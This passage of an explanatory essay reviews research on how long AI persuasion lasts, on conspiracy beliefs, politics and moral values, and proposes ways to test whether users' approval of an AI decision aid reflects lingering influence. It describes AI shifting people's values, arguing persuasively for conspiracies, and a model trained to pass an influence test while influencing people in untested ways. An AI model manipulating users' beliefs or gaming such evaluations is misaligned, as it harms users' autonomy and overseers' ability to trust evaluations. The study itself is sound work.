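Most of the evidence is about opinions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for about eight minutes, while a control group talked to the model about something else. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average. In the first of two experiments, they asked again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change since the conversation.

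The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in the paper's data and in how the researchers screened participants. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data, and they still report an effect after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the paper's results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

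Political persuasion seems to fade faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could change British adults' minds about political issues. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its immediate effect remained.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the longest follow-up so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in conversations about British policies, then re-surveyed 2,782 participants five to ten months later, in most cases after about ten. The AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.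 In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation.

These results don't fit a constant rate of decay. If 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 0.01% would be left after ten months. The two sets of experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the influence disappears quickly and a small part lasts.

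In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to a standard, namely how much weight each person gave to moral rules and, separately, to overall consequences. They estimated these weights from the pattern of 124 participants' answers to 20 moral dilemmas. Participants first judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed them with one of two chatbots, chosen at random, and judged them again. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. Two weeks after that discussion, participants judged the dilemmas alone once more.

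| | Difference between the groups just after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on rules | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 |
| Weight on consequences | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 |

Each group had moved towards its own chatbot's theory, and much of the difference remained two weeks later. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found had largely disappeared by the next dilemma, but their chatbots weren't promoting a theory and discussed only one case. Participants in the newer experiment judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their conclusions. However, a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts also affected people's views on social policies, which memory of the dilemmas wouldn't explain.

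### A lasting change isn't always a good one

Some lasting changes look like learning. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment in which reflective conversations with AI increased intellectual humility, which is roughly a person's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was as large 14 days later as it was immediately after the conversations.

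But the two moral chatbots also had lasting effects, and they pushed people in opposite directions. A developer who had built only one of them would have found a lasting change in its users' values and might have taken it for moral progress.

An influence also doesn't have to last to be good. If Nadia has gone back to using long words a year after her writing course because nobody reads her drafts any more, that doesn't show that her teacher manipulated her.

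### Martin's verdict over time

Martin's weight on pay fell from 0.7 to 0.4 while he talked to his AI aid, and he took job B. If some of that shift later fades, the gain he reports from having taken job B is:

reported gain = −1.3 + 2.7 × share of the shift that remains

He goes back to preferring job A once this falls below zero, which happens when less than about 48% of the shift remains (1.3 / 2.7). The table compares two cases. In the first, the whole shift fades, halving each month. In the second, half the shift is permanent and the other half fades at that same rate.

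| Time since the conversation | Gain he reports if the whole shift fades | Gain he reports if half is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.40 | +1.40 |
| 1 month | +0.05 | +0.73 |
| 2 months | −0.63 | +0.39 |
| 6 months | −1.26 | +0.07 |

In the first case, Martin changes his mind after about 32 days. In the second, he never does, however long the developer waits, because the permanent half of the shift is worth 1.35, which is more than the 1.3 he lost by his prior standard.

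If the shift in Martin's weights faded as quickly as the shifts in political opinion in the 2025 experiments, at most 42% of it would remain after a month and he would already prefer job A. If it lasted as well as the changes in conspiracy beliefs, he would still prefer job B after two months. Nobody has measured how quickly people return to their old view of how much pay matters.

People facing close decisions need the longest delay. Suppose someone starts with a weight of 0.6 on pay, which makes job A only 0.4 better, and the aid lowers that weight by the same 0.3. They won't prefer job A again until less than 15% of the shift remains. If the whole shift fades at the same rate as before, that takes nearly three months.

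The calculation also leaves out how job B itself would change Martin's preferences. Suppose six months of free evenings would lower anyone's weight on pay by 0.15. Martin's weight would then settle at 0.55 even if the aid's direct influence disappeared, and he prefers job B whenever his weight is below about 0.56. He would approve of job B because he had got used to it, although he took it only because of the aid. Ideally, the developer would ask him after the persuasion has faded but before he has adapted to the job, though there may be no such time.

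### Why approval might rise

Gardner and colleagues found that, once home, psychiatric patients were more likely to say they had needed to be in hospital. A larger study shows that such a rise can have many explanations. For *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010) recruited 2,326 people who had been admitted against their will to hospitals in 11 European countries. They asked patients to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right) and counted any score above 5 as approval. Overall, approval rose from 55% after one month to 63% after three. Across countries, it ranged from 39% to 71% after one month and from 46% to 86% after three.

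Laws on involuntary admission are based on the assumption that severe symptoms can stop people from recognising that they need care. Most patients should be past the acute phase after three months, so they may be judging the admission more accurately. But fewer were still in hospital by then (14%, compared with half at one month), and an admission may be easier to accept once it is over.

Other people may also have influenced the patients. Those who lived with others approved more often than those who lived alone, and Priebe and colleagues suggest that talking to partners about the illness may be one reason. Such conversations could have given patients facts they had missed while ill, or just worn down their objections.

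Drop-out could also explain the rise. At one month, 1,732 patients answered the question, and the percentages imply that about 950 approved and 780 didn't. At three months, 1,497 answered, of whom about 940 approved and 550 didn't. The number who approved hardly changed, so the percentage rose because there were fewer critics. Critics may have changed their minds or left the study. The patients who stayed were similar to the original group in characteristics such as age and diagnosis, but they may still have had different opinions of their admission.

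However, drop-out can't explain the whole rise. In Poland, 138 patients answered at one month and 137 at three, yet approval rose from 49% to 61%. In England, it rose from 47% to 54%, with only one fewer patient answering the second time. Approval doesn't always rise with time. In Sweden, it fell from 58% to 46%, although fewer than 60 patients there answered each time.

If endorsement of an AI aid rose from 55% to 63% between the first and third months, the developer would have to consider several explanations. Users might have discovered benefits that took time to appear, as may have happened in Levitt's coin-toss study. They might have adapted to their choices, or the unhappy ones might have stopped replying.

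### Who is still there to answer

If a developer waits a long time before asking users for their views, most may not respond. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and approached them again about a year later. Only 439, or 37.1%, completed the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for drop-out, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

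Suppose a developer gets the same response rate and 90% of those who answer endorse their choices. The true figure could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the people who didn't answer would have endorsed theirs, to 96%, if all of them would have. With only 14% missing, it would be between 77% and 91%. Costello and colleagues lost 14% of their participants by the follow-up. When they assumed that all of these people had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect was smaller but still clear.

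People who give up on an aid may be the ones it served worst. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a follow-up survey four weeks after its final interview, but invited only people who had completed the full study. A developer that did the same would not hear in its survey from users who left in the first week.

The people who stay may keep using the aid. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants became slightly more inclined to follow the chatbot's advice as the sessions went on, whether or not it had any information about them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study of 981 people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day. When the conversations were personal, participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI. In two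 shorter experiments, talking to an AI about an emotional experience made people more willing to choose an AI afterwards, even if they had originally asked for a human.

If Ruth turns to the chatbot whenever she misses her parents, it can repeat its suggestion about guilt every week for six months. If she also talks to her friends less, she will hear fewer other views during that time. In an experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how the persuasive effect of short conversations fades. They say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

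### A break from the aid

To find out how much approval depends on continued use, the developer could ask a randomly chosen half of its users to stop using this and other chatbots for eight weeks before they answer the questionnaire. Suppose 88% of those who continue endorse their choices, but only 74% of those who stop. The 14-point difference could mean that the chatbot's influence fades without continued use, or that people who stop miss its support and feel worse about everything.

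To help tell these explanations apart, the developer could ask people to rate the fictional engineers from the test of Ruth's chatbot again. If people who took the break now take off more points for living far from one's parents, and so move back towards their original ratings, continued conversations were probably sustaining the change in their standards. If they rate all four engineers lower by the same amount, they may just be in a worse mood.

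Eight weeks is a guess. The developer could ask a small group of users to rate the engineers every two weeks during a longer break and see when their ratings stop changing. No break would undo a permanent shift, so the developer would still need ratings from before the first conversation.

A break from the aid could help more before the decision than after it. If Martin's entire shift faded by half each month, he would prefer job A again after 32 days without the aid, and could still take it if both employers were willing to wait. Job offers often expire sooner than that, but the aid could at least suggest that users spend a few days without it before making a hard-to-reverse decision.

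### Several dates and an opposing case

A single survey can't show whether approval is rising or falling. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations between people and AI held in several waves, criticises research on AI persuasion for often treating attitude change as a single end-point. The developer could survey users after a week, a month, three months and six months. It should publish these dates in advance, since otherwise it could report only the one that made its chatbot look best.

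Ruth might feel bound to repeat her first survey answer. The developer could avoid this by surveying each user only once, on a randomly assigned date. It should survey the control group on the same dates.

The developer can present another view during the wait rather than hope that users come across one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more than those who heard the case against it. Later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

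Ruth has no factual error to correct, but before she answers the questionnaire she could read the best honest case for staying near her parents, ideally written by someone who stayed and is glad of it. This text might unsettle anyone who had moved, so the developer should also show it to people who moved without using the chatbot. If 30% of users change their minds but only 10% of the others do, the users' approval probably depended partly on not having heard the other side. The developer should ask both groups again a few weeks later, because the influence of the opposing case may fade too.

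### Keeping track of people who leave

Before the first conversation, an outside organisation could collect users' contact details and ask for permission to get in touch even if they delete their accounts. It could pay everyone the same amount to answer a questionnaire later, whether or not they still use the chatbot. If someone refuses, it could ask only whether they would make the same choice again.

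Some people will still not reply. The developer should report how many, and give the lowest and highest endorsement rates possible given the missing answers. If more people drop out of the chatbot group than the control group, the developer should also report that, because comparing only those who remain could then be misleading.

### Models that change before the answers arrive

Developers can release new AI models before a long follow-up is finished. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and re-surveyed people in September. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the developers of both have since released newer ones. By the time Ruth answers her questionnaire, the version she talked to may no longer be available. If she kept using the chatbot, she may have talked to two or three versions, so the developer will need a record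 of which one she used when she decided.

Simulating outcomes, as Liang and colleagues did to train their shopping chatbots, would be quicker. But a simulation for Ruth would have to predict both how the job would turn out and how her values would change over six months.

The developer could instead use results from older versions to find early signs of later regret. For example, users whose ratings of the fictional engineers moved most by the third evening might be more likely to regret their choices at six months. The developer could then test a new version in a few days by measuring the same shift. A new version may influence people in ways that this test misses, especially if the developer has trained it to do well on the test. The developer should therefore keep following a sample of each version's users for the full six months.

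These later results can't affect the decision to release a version, but they can still help the people who used it. If people like Ruth tend to regret moving, the developer can tell her while she may still be able to go back.
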